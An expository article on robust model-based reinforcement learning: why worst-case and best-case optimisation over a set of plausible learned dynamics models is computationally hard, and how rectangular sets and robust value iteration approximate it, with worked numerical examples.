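# Max-min optimisation over learned dynamics models in reinforcement learning: why it is intractable and how it is approximated

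## The problem: choosing a policy when many models fit the data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes a series of decisions, learns from the rewards that follow. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and it uses these predictions to work out much of its behaviour. It then needs fewer trials in the real world, but its behaviour depends on a model learned from limited data, and many different models nearly always fit such data. Max-min and max-max optimisation are two ways of choosing behaviour without deciding which of these models is right. Max-min optimisation chooses the behaviour with the highest worst-case reward across the models, while max-max optimisation chooses the one with the highest best-case reward.

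The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent finds itself in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, collects a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$, whose probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ depends only on $s$ and $a$. Curi (2022), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Practical Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, uses the example of a car that learns to brake: the state might hold the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, and the action would be the pressure on the brakes. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. A dynamics model is a function or probability table that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The quantity to maximise is the return, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines as

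$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

the expected sum of rewards when the agent follows $\pi$ and the world follows $P$. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. One can read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the process stops at each step, so that $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ is a kind of effective horizon: 10 steps at $\gamma=0.9$, 100 steps at $\gamma=0.99$. Some methods add up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps instead.

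Learning then runs in a loop. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) describes its standard form. The agent runs its current policy in the real environment and records every transition. It refits the dynamics model to all the transitions so far, improves the policy by simulating in the new model, and runs the improved policy in the environment. In offline reinforcement learning, data is collected only once, and the learner has to work from a log of past decisions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials and online education as examples, because nobody has an accurate simulator of patients or students, and trial and error on them can do harm.

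### Why a single fitted model invites trouble

The obvious procedure is to fit the best model one can and optimise the policy as if that model were true. However, fitting minimises prediction error, while the policy is meant to maximise reward, a mismatch that the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists first among the limitations of model-based methods. A model can predict well on average over the data and still be badly wrong in a few states. If the errors there raise the simulated return, a good optimiser will find those states. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models, describes the result as artificially high returns that do not transfer to the true environment. This is called model exploitation, and it can happen without bad luck. The optimiser compares a great many policies by their simulated returns, each of which is a true return plus some error, so the policy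 it selects tends to be one whose return is greatly overestimated.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. For finite sets of states and actions, it proves that any two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them makes every policy equally good. The result holds over the set of all stationary policies (those that depend only on the current state), and also over only the near-optimal ones. More data can therefore shrink the reversals, but cannot eliminate them unless the learned model ranks policies exactly as the real world does.

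Their possible size depends heavily on the horizon. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\Delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the true and the predicted next-state distribution (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). Rearranging the paper's bound, which is tight, shows that each model may prefer its own favourite by as much as

$$\frac{\Delta\,h(h-1)}{1+\Delta(h-1)}.$$

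With $\Delta=0.01$, this comes to about 0.8 out of a maximum return of 10 at $\gamma=0.9$, and about 50 out of 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. In the second case, a one per cent error per step can therefore reverse a difference in return of about half the maximum.

These are worst cases. The theorem proves that a misleading pair of policies exists, but it does not prove that an optimiser will choose the wrong one. *Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a planner that works inside a learned model. The paper compares predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated two-link pendulum, and finds only small differences over three random seeds with ten test episodes each. It attributes this to the short prediction horizon and to the planner starting afresh at every step. The result agrees with the formula above, but it comes from a single task, and the paper acknowledges that models of other environments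 may be less accurate.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons, which look alike in a prediction but call for opposite treatment. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself. A car braking from the same speed on the same road stops at a slightly different point each time, and repeating the test will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. If nobody has yet braked on ice, the model's prediction for ice is a guess, and some runs on ice would improve it.

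The return $R(\pi,P)$ already averages over the randomness in the environment, so the minimum or maximum over models should range over epistemic uncertainty alone. An exploring agent that confuses this randomness with epistemic uncertainty keeps returning to noisy states where it has nothing left to learn, and a cautious agent that does so avoids states whose odds it already knows. Many practical algorithms avoid making the distinction by averaging over both at once and maximising the expected return, which Curi and colleagues call greedy exploitation.

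### The plausible set

The plausible set consists of all dynamics models that are statistically consistent with the data at a chosen confidence level $1-\delta$. It has four common forms.

With a small number of states and actions one can count how often each transition occurred, which gives an estimated distribution $\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ for every pair, and then draw a ball around each:

$$\{P : D\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le \epsilon_{s,a}\ \text{for all } s,a\}.$$

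The distance $D$ may be the largest absolute difference in probability, the sum of absolute differences, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The radius shrinks as observations of that state and action accumulate.

Counting fails when states are continuous. If each coordinate of the next state is a weighted sum of known features plus noise, $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)+\text{noise}$, regression yields an estimate $\hat\theta$ and a confidence ellipsoid over the parameters:

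$$\{\theta : (\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Lambda(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\rho\},\qquad \Lambda=\lambda I+\sum_i\phi(s_i,a_i)\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top .$$

Here $\rho$ sets the confidence level and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that keeps the regression stable. The ellipsoid is narrow in the feature directions that the data cover often and wide in the others.

A third form needs no such structure. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, start from any class $\mathcal M$ of candidate models and keep those whose average log-likelihood on the $n$ recorded transitions comes within a tolerance $\zeta$ of the best in the class:

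$$\Big\{P\in\mathcal M : \tfrac1n\sum_i\ln P(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\ \ge\ \max_{P'\in\mathcal M}\tfrac1n\sum_i\ln P'(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)-\zeta\Big\}.$$

For a finite class, $\zeta$ is proportional to $\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)/n$, so the set shrinks as the amount of data grows. The guarantee assumes that the true dynamics belong to $\mathcal M$.

The fourth form is a band around the prediction. The statistical model supplies a mean $\mu(s,a)$ and an epistemic standard deviation $\sigma(s,a)$, and the set contains every function $\tilde f$ that satisfies

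$$|\tilde f(s,a)-\mu(s,a)|\le\beta\,\sigma(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s,a,$$

coordinate by coordinate. Most of the methods for continuous control build on this version, because Gaussian processes and ensembles of neural networks both deliver a mean and a spread.

Each of these sets is of little use if the true dynamics lie outside it. For the band, Curi and colleagues require that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics stay within $\beta_t\sigma_t$ of $\mu_t$ simultaneously for every state, action, coordinate and round $t$ of learning. A model that meets this condition is called calibrated. A single miss anywhere counts as failure, so this is much stricter than the everyday sense of the word, which only requires 90 per cent error bars to cover about 90 per cent of the test points.

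Gaussian processes, which estimate an unknown function from data and quantify the uncertainty of the estimate, provably meet the condition if the true dynamics are regular enough for the method's kernel (the function that sets how similar the outputs at nearby points are expected to be). The formula for $\beta_t$ then contains a bound on that regularity, which a practitioner seldom knows. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Curi rescales their $\sigma$ until the predicted frequencies match those on held-out data. This is sensible, but it ensures calibration only in the everyday sense and only in regions that earlier policies visited, and a newly optimised policy may well go elsewhere.

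The sets also differ in whether a model's transitions out of one state constrain its transitions out of another. A set is s-rectangular if the admissible transitions out of each state can be chosen independently of those out of other states, and sa-rectangular if they can be chosen independently for each state-action pair. Grand-Clément gives an example in which an unknown probability $p$ governs the transitions out of two states. The set is not rectangular if both states share the same $p$, but it is if they have separate probabilities $p$ and $p'$.

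In the braking example, the grip of a given tyre on wet asphalt may be a single unknown number, so evidence about it at 50 km/h also applies at 80 km/h. A rectangular set omits this link, so the worst-case model can combine good grip at one speed with terrible grip at the other. The separate balls and the band, as written above, are sa-rectangular, but the ellipsoid and the likelihood set generally are not, because all states share one parameter vector or one limit on total misfit. Replacing such a set with a larger rectangular one is a relaxation, which often makes the optimisation easier and cannot raise the worst case or lower the best.

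### The worst case and the best case

Write $\mathcal P$ for the plausible set. The two problems are

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\pi\,\max_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P).$$

Max-max and max-min share an inner problem, which is to find the model in $\mathcal P$ that gives a fixed policy its highest or lowest expected return. Reversing the sign of every reward turns the minimum into a maximum, so an algorithm that can solve one version for arbitrary rewards can solve the other, and neither is tractable for general sets. The outer problems differ because max-max chooses both the policy and the model to increase the return, so one can improve them jointly. In max-min the model is chosen to reduce the return, and a policy change that helps against the current worst model may simply make another model the worst.

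A toy example shows why someone might use max-min or max-max. A delivery robot knows a corridor that returns 5. It has never tried a shortcut, which returns 8 if the floor is firm and 1 if it is soft, and both possibilities fit the data equally well. Max-min picks the corridor because its worst case is 5, while the shortcut's is 1. Max-max picks the shortcut because it could return 8. The shortcut's average return is 4.5, so an agent that maximises the average also takes the corridor, and it never switches because it never finds out whether the shortcut's floor is firm. The right choice depends on whether the robot will make the trip once or a thousand times.

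For learning from a fixed dataset the case for the minimum is strong, and the argument that Uehara and Sun give is short. Let $P^*$ be the true dynamics, $\hat\pi$ the max-min policy and $\underline R(\pi)$ the worst-case return of a policy $\pi$. If $\mathcal P$ contains $P^*$, then $\hat\pi$ really earns at least $\underline R(\hat\pi)$, which is at least $\underline R(\pi)$ for any rival $\pi$. Hence

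$$R(\pi,P^*)-R(\hat\pi,P^*)\ \le\ R(\pi,P^*)-\underline R(\pi).$$

The right-hand side measures only how far the rival's worst-case value falls below its true value. This gap is small if the data cover the places the rival visits, even if they cover no other policy. The shortfall is at most a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{-2}\sqrt{C\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)/n}$, up to constants inside the logarithm, where $C$ measures how large a candidate model's error can be along the rival's path relative to its error on the data. Earlier guarantees that assumed no more about the model class needed good coverage of all policies. The theorem bounds the amount of data needed but assumes that the max-min problem can be solved.

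Robustness and safety are also reasons to judge a policy by its worst case over the plausible models. A braking policy must work with worn tyres and heavy loads that never occurred in training. More data will not reduce the set of models describing such variation to a single model, because the conditions will keep changing. A safety constraint, such as never hitting the obstacle, must be checked against the largest cost that any plausible model predicts. Curi uses this worst-case cost in a safety filter, which switches to a backup policy whenever it cannot verify that the constraint holds.

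Exploration reverses the argument. Suppose that in round $t$ the agent plays the max-max policy $\pi_t$, together with its most favourable model $\tilde P_t$. If $\mathcal P$ contains the truth, the best policy $\pi^*$ cannot really earn more than the optimistic value $R(\pi_t,\tilde P_t)$, and so

$$R(\pi^*,P^*)-R(\pi_t,P^*)\ \le\ R(\pi_t,\tilde P_t)-R(\pi_t,P^*).$$

The left-hand side is the round's contribution to the regret, the total return lost during learning compared with always playing the best policy. The right-hand side is the amount by which the agent overrated the policy it ran. If that amount is large, the run is likely to visit states and actions where the models still disagree, and the resulting data narrow the set of models. An optimistic agent therefore either does well or learns something. With a fixed dataset, optimism is a mistake because the agent collects no new data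 to correct its overestimates.

In 2020, Curi and colleagues compared greedy and optimistic agents on a simulated pendulum, where an agent earns reward only when the pendulum is upright and is penalised for every push. When the penalties were high, the greedy agents left the pendulum hanging because the expected reward of swinging it up did not outweigh them, while the optimistic agent swung it up reliably. They also note that optimism is not always necessary, since greedy exploitation is provably good enough in linear-quadratic control, where the dynamics are linear and the reward is quadratic.

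### The choices a practitioner faces

Anyone building or judging such a method first needs to know how hard the exact problem is for the chosen set of models, since this determines whether an approximation is needed. The next choice is whether to use a rectangular or otherwise structured set, for which exact algorithms exist, and accept the more extreme cases it includes. For exploration with continuous states, hallucinated control inputs give the agent imaginary extra actions that move the predicted next state anywhere inside the band. Letting an adversary choose these actions turns the same method into worst-case planning. An ensemble of a few models trained separately on the same data can replace the whole set, as can random samples from it. With a fixed dataset, the dynamics model itself can be trained as the policy's opponent. The approach that needs the least computation drops the inner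 problem and adds to the reward, or subtracts from it, a term proportional to the model's epistemic uncertainty. Each of these options replaces the original problem with a different one, so the last decision is how to check that the replacement is close enough to trust.

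## Why the exact problem is hard

A computer can quickly find the best policy for one known model with finitely many states and actions, for instance by linear programming. When there is a set of models, even computing the worst return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, and so may take far too long. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, so most computer scientists believe that none exists.

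### The Hamiltonian-cycle reduction

A Hamiltonian cycle in a directed graph visits every vertex exactly once and then returns to the start. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors to turn this question into an inner problem, so a fast method for every inner problem would also detect Hamiltonian cycles quickly.

The states are the $n$ vertices of the graph. There is only one action, so there is only one policy. The agent starts in a state $s_0$ and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there and 0 elsewhere. The plausible set contains every transition matrix that moves only along the graph's edges and is doubly stochastic, which means that each row sums to 1 and the total probability of entering each state, given by its column sum, is also 1. A short list of linear equations and inequalities describes this set, so it is convex.

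The worst model keeps the agent away from $s_0$ for as long as possible. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps between one visit to $s_0$ and the next. Successive trips are independent, so

$$R=1+\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]+\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]}.$$

The column condition makes all states that the agent can reach from $s_0$ equally frequent in the long run. The average trip length $\mathbb E[\tau]$ therefore equals the number of those states, which is at most $n$. Since $\gamma^\tau$ is a convex function of $\tau$, Jensen's inequality gives $\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]\ge\gamma^{\mathbb E[\tau]}\ge\gamma^n$, and hence

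$$R\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the model that follows it with certainty brings the agent back every $n$ steps and attains this bound. Conversely, suppose some model attains the bound. Then every trip must take exactly $n$ steps, because any spread in $\tau$ would make Jensen's inequality strict. By Birkhoff's theorem, the model is a weighted average of permutation matrices, each of which sends every state to one successor along an edge of the graph. If the cycle through $s_0$ in one of these permutations were shorter than $n$, the model would follow it with positive probability and bring the agent back early. So the cycle has length $n$ and is Hamiltonian. The worst return therefore equals $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

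In a small example, four states A, B, C and D are the corners of a square, with two-way streets along the sides. The agent starts at A, and $\gamma=0.9$. The round trip through all four corners brings the agent back to A every four steps, and the worst return is $1/(1-0.9^4)=2.91$. If the street between D and A is closed in both directions, no such round trip exists. The row and column conditions then allow only one model, which moves the agent back and forth between A and B (and between C and D). The agent is back at A every two steps, and the worst return rises to $1/(1-0.9^2)=5.26$. It is easy to see whether a round trip exists with four states, but no known method for checking this is always fast on large graphs.

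### Optimism is no easier

Because the construction has only one policy, the max-min problem is the same as the inner problem of evaluating that policy, so it is also NP-hard. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) state in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that both problems are NP-hard for general convex sets, and credit the results to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013).

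The same graph shows that the optimistic problem is also hard. If the reward at A is $-1$ instead of 1, the most favourable model keeps the agent away from A for as long as possible, and the best return is $-2.91$ if the round trip exists and $-5.26$ if the street is closed. The rewards need not be negative, because adding 1 to every reward adds $1/(1-\gamma)=10$ to every return and changes the two values to 7.09 and 4.74. With only one policy, max-max again coincides with its inner problem, so optimising the policy and model jointly does not remove the hardness.

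A different proof, by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, translates an integer program with $m$ constraints into the problem of evaluating a policy over a set bounded by $m$ half-spaces, according to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). It shows that the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even if all numbers in the input are small, and that finding an approximate answer is hard as well as finding an exact one.

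The extension to approximate answers matters because little about them follows from the Hamiltonian-cycle argument when the discount factor is fixed. With 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$, a full round trip gives a return of 1.0000266 and a trip that misses one state gives 1.0000295, a difference too small to matter in practice. If such graphs were the only hard cases, practitioners could reasonably ignore the theorem.

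### Where the difficulty comes from

With all its streets open, the square has only two unknowns. Let $a$ be the probability of going from A to B. The column condition then forces the probability of going from C to D to equal $a$ as well. Let $b$ be the probability of going from B to A, which must also be the probability of going from D to C. The chance that the agent is back at A after two steps is

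$$q=ab+(1-a)(1-b),$$

and working out the trip lengths gives

$$R=\frac{1-\gamma^2q}{(1-\gamma^2)(1+\gamma^2-2\gamma^2q)},$$

which rises with $q$. The two round trips, clockwise ($a=1$, $b=0$) and anticlockwise ($a=0$, $b=1$), both have $q=0$ and a return of 2.91. The two shuttles ($a=b=1$ and $a=b=0$) have $q=1$ and a return of 5.26.

The model with $a=b=\tfrac12$, in which the agent picks a street at random at every corner, lies halfway between the two round trips. Its return of 3.13 is higher than that of either round trip, so the return is not a convex function of the model. The same model also lies halfway between the two shuttles, and its return is lower than that of either shuttle, so the return is not concave either. The gradient at this model is zero, so a gradient method started there does not move. In this small case, a slight perturbation would be enough to get it moving. On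 a graph with $n$ states, however, the set of models can have as many as $n!$ vertices, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time descent method always ends at the vertex with the lowest return.

The products in $q$ are typical. For a fixed stationary policy, let $L$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states, $r$ the vector of expected rewards and $p_0$ the distribution of the first state. Then

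$$R=p_0^\top(r+\gamma Lr+\gamma^2L^2r+\dots)=p_0^\top(I-\gamma L)^{-1}r.$$

The unknown probabilities are in $L$, so taking powers of $L$ multiplies them by one another and by themselves. The same unknown applies each time the agent returns to a state, and in the square, $a$ also applies at both A and C.

Non-convexity alone does not explain the hardness, however. As Grand-Clément points out, the return depends on the policy in much the same way as on the model, with similar products, yet finding the best policy for a known model is easy. This is because a policy's action in each state can be chosen independently of its actions in other states. Dynamic programming relies on this independence to improve the decisions one state at a time. The worst-case model has the same independence only if the plausible set is rectangular.

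Dropping the column condition makes the square's plausible set rectangular, so the worst model is easy to find, one state at a time. That model sends the agent from A to B and then back and forth between B and C forever, so the only reward comes from the initial visit. The relaxation therefore lowers the worst-case return from 2.91 to 1.

*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) also places the main difficulty in the inner problem. It proves that whenever dynamic programming can evaluate every stationary policy, one can also compute the best stationary policy efficiently.

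### Mixtures of a few known models

The problem can remain hard even when the plausible set has very few unknowns. *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent that has $K$ ready-made simulators, and assumes that the real environment is a mixture of them. The mixture weights may vary with known features of the state and action. The data rule out some weights, and the rest form a region bounded by flat faces, which is a very convenient shape.

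To explore, the agent needs the weights in this region under which the best achievable return is highest. In the simplest case the weights $w_k$ are the same everywhere, and the best value $V_h(s)$ from step $h$ onwards satisfies

$$V_h(s)=\max_a\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\Big(r_k(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_k(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big).$$

Both $w_k$ and $V_{h+1}$ are unknown, and the equation multiplies them. Such constraints are called bilinear, and they are not convex even though each factor enters linearly. Modi and colleagues knew of no efficient way to solve the problem, even for finitely many states and actions, so they assume an oracle, a subroutine that returns the optimistic model. Their guarantee bounds the number of trial runs by a polynomial that does not depend on the number of states, but it does not bound the computing time. The lack of a known fast method is weaker evidence than a proof of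 hardness, although the bilinear structure is the same as in the square.

With two simulators and a single constant weight, the inner problem becomes a search along a line, which a fine grid can solve. But if the agent does not know where each model applies, even two models can leave it short of information, which a faster computer would not fix. Modi and colleagues construct a binary tree of depth $H$ and two models that agree on every transition. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. The real environment follows the first model at a single leaf and the second everywhere else. Any learner must then try a number of leaves proportional to $2^H$, which is about a million at $H=20$.

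### Two models and a policy with a memory

Two models are also enough to show that the best policy may need memory. In an example from Grand-Clément, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions in a start state. One action leads to a good state with reward 1, the other leads to a bad state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the start. Action 1 leads to the good state under the first model, action 2 does under the second, and the data do not show which model is true.

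An agent that knew the model would reach the good state on every trip and earn $\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\dots=\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, or 4.74 at $\gamma=0.9$. A stationary policy, which ignores the past, can only choose action 1 with some fixed probability $x$. It earns $4.74x$ under one model and $4.74(1-x)$ under the other. Its worst-case return is highest at $x=\tfrac12$, where it equals 2.37.

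Now let the agent choose at random on the first trip and look at where it lands. From then on it knows which action is good and keeps to it. Its return is

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}+\frac{\gamma^3}{1-\gamma^2}=0.45+3.84=4.29$$

under either model. No policy can guarantee more. Averaged over the two models, the first trip succeeds half the time whatever the agent does, and the worst case cannot exceed the average. Knowing the true model in advance would add only 0.45.

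The size of the guarantee depends heavily on which further models the set contains, as the following values at $\gamma=0.9$ show.

| Plausible set | Best guarantee without memory | Best guarantee with memory |
|---|---|---|
| The two models only | 2.37 | 4.29 |
| The two models and all their mixtures | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| A separate choice of model for each action | 0 | 0 |

Adding the mixtures makes the set convex, which usually helps an optimiser. But the set then includes the even mixture, in which each action leads to the good state with probability one half on every trip. Under that model there is nothing to learn, so memory gives no advantage. The original pair represents epistemic uncertainty, which one observation removes, whereas the randomness in the even mixture is aleatoric.

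If the worst-case model can combine the behaviour of action 1 from one model with that of action 2 from the other, both actions lead to the bad state, and the guarantee falls to 0 for every policy. This is still a valid lower bound, but it cannot help choose a policy, because the policy that earns 4.29 under both original models now has the same bound as every other. The same relaxation leaves the optimistic value unchanged in this example, at 4.74 for all three sets.

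Memory also enlarges the search. Discounting makes later rewards negligible, so a policy can come within a chosen tolerance of the best guarantee by using its memory for only a limited number of steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.1, 44 steps are enough. But with 10 states and 2 actions, there are about $10^{57}$ possible histories of that length. In the example, the agent needs to remember only which action works, but in general such a short summary of the history may not exist.

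An algorithm that searches only stationary policies will find the guarantee of 2.37 in this example and miss the 4.29. How much this matters depends on whether the agent keeps learning after it plans. An agent that refits its model and replans after every trip would discard the false model after the first trip, so refitting would make up for the policy's lack of memory. A stationary policy trained once on a fixed log and then frozen can't use what happens on the first trip to change how it acts on later ones.

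Even where a stationary policy is optimal, its probabilities may be irrational. Grand-Clément gives a problem with two states, two actions and $\gamma=\tfrac12$ in which the only optimal stationary policy chooses the first action with probability $\sqrt3-1\approx0.732$. Ordinary planning with rational data always has an optimal policy with rational probabilities, but here an algorithm can only approximate the optimal policy to a stated tolerance. This matters little in practice, since the rounded policy is almost as good and this particular problem belongs to a class for which fast methods exist.

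### What hardness does not show

NP-hardness concerns the worst instances of a problem. If P ≠ NP, no method can be both fast and correct on every instance, but one may still work well on the problems that arise in practice. Many graphs, for example, have Hamiltonian cycles that are easy to find. Grand-Clément and colleagues explicitly do not claim that a problem is impossible to solve when dynamic programming fails. It is still possible to approximate a solution or exploit special structure in the problem.

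The difficulty of the inner problem depends heavily on the width of the plausible set. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $h$ again be the effective horizon, and let $\Delta$ now be the largest total variation distance between the model at the centre of the set and any other model in it. For a fixed stationary policy, expanding the return around the centre gives a term linear in the model error and a remainder. The linear term is at most $\Delta h(h-1)$ in size, and the remainder is at most $2\Delta^2h(h-1)^2$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\Delta=0.001$, these bounds are 0.09 and 0.0016, so one can ignore the remainder and minimise the linear term. This is easy over a convex set such as an ellipsoid, even if the set links distant states. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\Delta=0.01$, the bound on the remainder is about twice the bound on the linear term, so these bounds no longer justify ignoring the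 remainder. The hard inner problems therefore arise with little data or long horizons.

The difficulty also depends on the shape of the set. Kumar and colleagues study a single ball around the whole estimated transition table, which limits the total error and so links all the states. They argue that the hardness proof from integer programming does not carry over, because that proof needs many separate linear constraints, and they call such problems "potentially tractable". This caution is appropriate, because the failure of one hardness proof does not supply a fast algorithm. They also assume that the ball is too small to make any probability negative, which excludes estimated tables that give any transition zero probability.

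### Continuous states and neural networks

The results so far concern finite tables. Dividing a continuous state space into a fine grid soon becomes impractical, since ten cells per coordinate make $10^{10}$ cells for a ten-dimensional state. The unknown dynamics are then a function of continuous variables, usually represented by a neural network with many thousands of weights. The inner problem is to find the network that gives the lowest (or highest) return among all those that fit the data well enough.

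Nobody can search this set exhaustively, and the available tools are local. Gradient descent starts from one network and changes its weights in small steps. The networks that fit well do not generally form a convex region of weight space. For example, swapping two hidden units and their connections leaves the function unchanged, but the network halfway between the two weight settings has two identical units and usually computes a different function. A search that starts from the fitted network may therefore never reach a very different network that fits equally well. The boundary of the set is also uncertain, because membership in the likelihood-based plausible set depends on how a model compares with the best fit in the class, and training a neural network finds a good fit without proving that it is the best.

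The return is also hard to optimise because its gradient with respect to the weights can be extremely large or almost zero, depending on the dynamics. Each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so the optimiser has to follow the effect of a change in the weights through every simulated step. If each step magnifies a small change by a factor of 1.2, fifty steps magnify it about 9,000 times, whereas if each step shrinks it by a factor of 0.8, almost nothing is left.

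Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a closely related obstacle for methods that learn value functions instead of dynamics models. Their algorithms also keep every function that fits the data and then pick the most optimistic or pessimistic one. They note that this search is computationally inefficient in general and attribute the inefficiency to non-convex optimisation, not to the particular loss function. For one-step decision problems, the search reduces to standard optimisation tasks that an oracle can handle. Practitioners often avoid the search and explore by occasionally taking a random action, which provably works when exploration is easy.

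A further drawback of local search over dynamics models is that its errors make a policy look safer than it is. If the search misses the worst network, the worst-case return it reports is too high. Starting the search from several separately trained networks may uncover a worse model, but cannot prove that none remains. An exactly solved relaxation errs on the safe side instead. For an optimistic agent, a failed local search understates the best-case return, so the agent may leave a promising region unexplored. A relaxation overstates that return and may send the agent to places that the data had already ruled out.

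## Choosing a set of models that can be solved exactly

One practical way to make the problem tractable is to choose a set of plausible models that lets dynamic programming solve it exactly. Dynamic programming computes the value of each state (the expected return from that state onwards) from the values of the states that may follow it. It finds the worst-case model one state at a time, which is valid if the set is rectangular, meaning that the transitions out of one state do not constrain those out of another. If the data produce a coupled set, in which they do, the designer has to enlarge it until it is rectangular and accept a lower guaranteed return, or find a special structure that allows an exact solution despite the coupling.

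### Robust value iteration

For a known model, the best value of each state satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big),$$

where the reward may depend on the next state. In an sa-rectangular set, every state-action pair has its own set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ of possible next-state distributions. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that the max-min values then satisfy

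$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big).$$

The minimum over complete models has moved inside the equation and become a separate small minimum for each pair.

To see why, fix a policy and let $U$ solve the same equation with the policy's action probabilities in place of the maximum. If the agent moves one step under any model in the set and then receives the value $U$ of the state it reaches, its expected return is at least $U(s)$, because $U(s)$ already assumes the worst distribution for that step. The same holds for every later step, so the policy's return under the model is at least $U(s)$. This bound holds for any plausible set. In an sa-rectangular set, the distributions for different pairs can be chosen independently, so the table that combines the minimising distributions of all pairs is itself a plausible model, and under it the policy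 earns exactly $U(s)$. In a coupled set this table may not be a member, and then $U$ is only a lower bound.

The minimising distribution for a state-action pair depends on the values of the next states, but not on how often the policy picks that action. The policy can therefore pick a single best action in each state instead of randomising. Grand-Clément shows that this holds even when the sets $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ are not convex.

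Robust value iteration starts from any guess, such as zero everywhere, and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a start from zero, 44 sweeps bring the values within 0.1 of the solution at $\gamma=0.9$, and 688 do so at $\gamma=0.99$. A good policy can require more accurate values, because if the values are off by $\epsilon$, the policy that looks best may have a guarantee up to $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the optimum. At $\gamma=0.9$, this loss can reach 1.8 when $\epsilon=0.1$, and limiting it to 0.1 takes 72 sweeps.

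Linear programming, the other standard method for a known model, scales poorly when extended to a set of models. Grand-Clément's linear program for sets with flat faces has a block of variables for every deterministic policy, so a problem with 10 states and 2 actions needs 1,024 blocks.

### One inner step

Suppose three next states have estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 10, 5 and 0, so the expected next value under the estimate is 6.5. Let the set contain every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.1 of the estimate, so that up to 0.1 of probability can move between next states. In the worst distribution, 0.1 moves from the most valuable state to the least valuable, which gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and an expected value of 5.5. In the best distribution, 0.1 moves the other way, which gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and an expected value of 7.5.

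With a larger budget, all the probability is removed from the most valuable state before any is taken from the next most valuable. With a budget of 0.6, the worst distribution is (0, 0.2, 0.8), with an expected value of 1. A program only has to sort the next states by value and move probability until the budget runs out. Balls based on Euclidean distance or the Kullback–Leibler divergence also have fast solvers.

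A second action has the same immediate reward and estimated probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which give an expected next value of 6.0. The agent has tried this action far more often than the first, so its budget is only 0.01 and its expected next value lies between 5.9 and 6.1. An agent that trusts the estimates picks the first action, whose estimated value is 6.5. Robust value iteration picks the second because its worst-case value is 5.9, compared with 5.5 for the first.

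The choice of distance determines which transitions the set allows. A total variation ball can include models that give probability to a state that has never followed this pair in the data. If such a state had a value of −20, the worst case for the first action would drop from 5.5 to 3.5. If the set instead limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the candidate from the estimate, a next state with an estimated probability of zero stays at zero, however bad that state is. With raw counts, that set is therefore unsuitable for guarding against rare disasters missing from the data.

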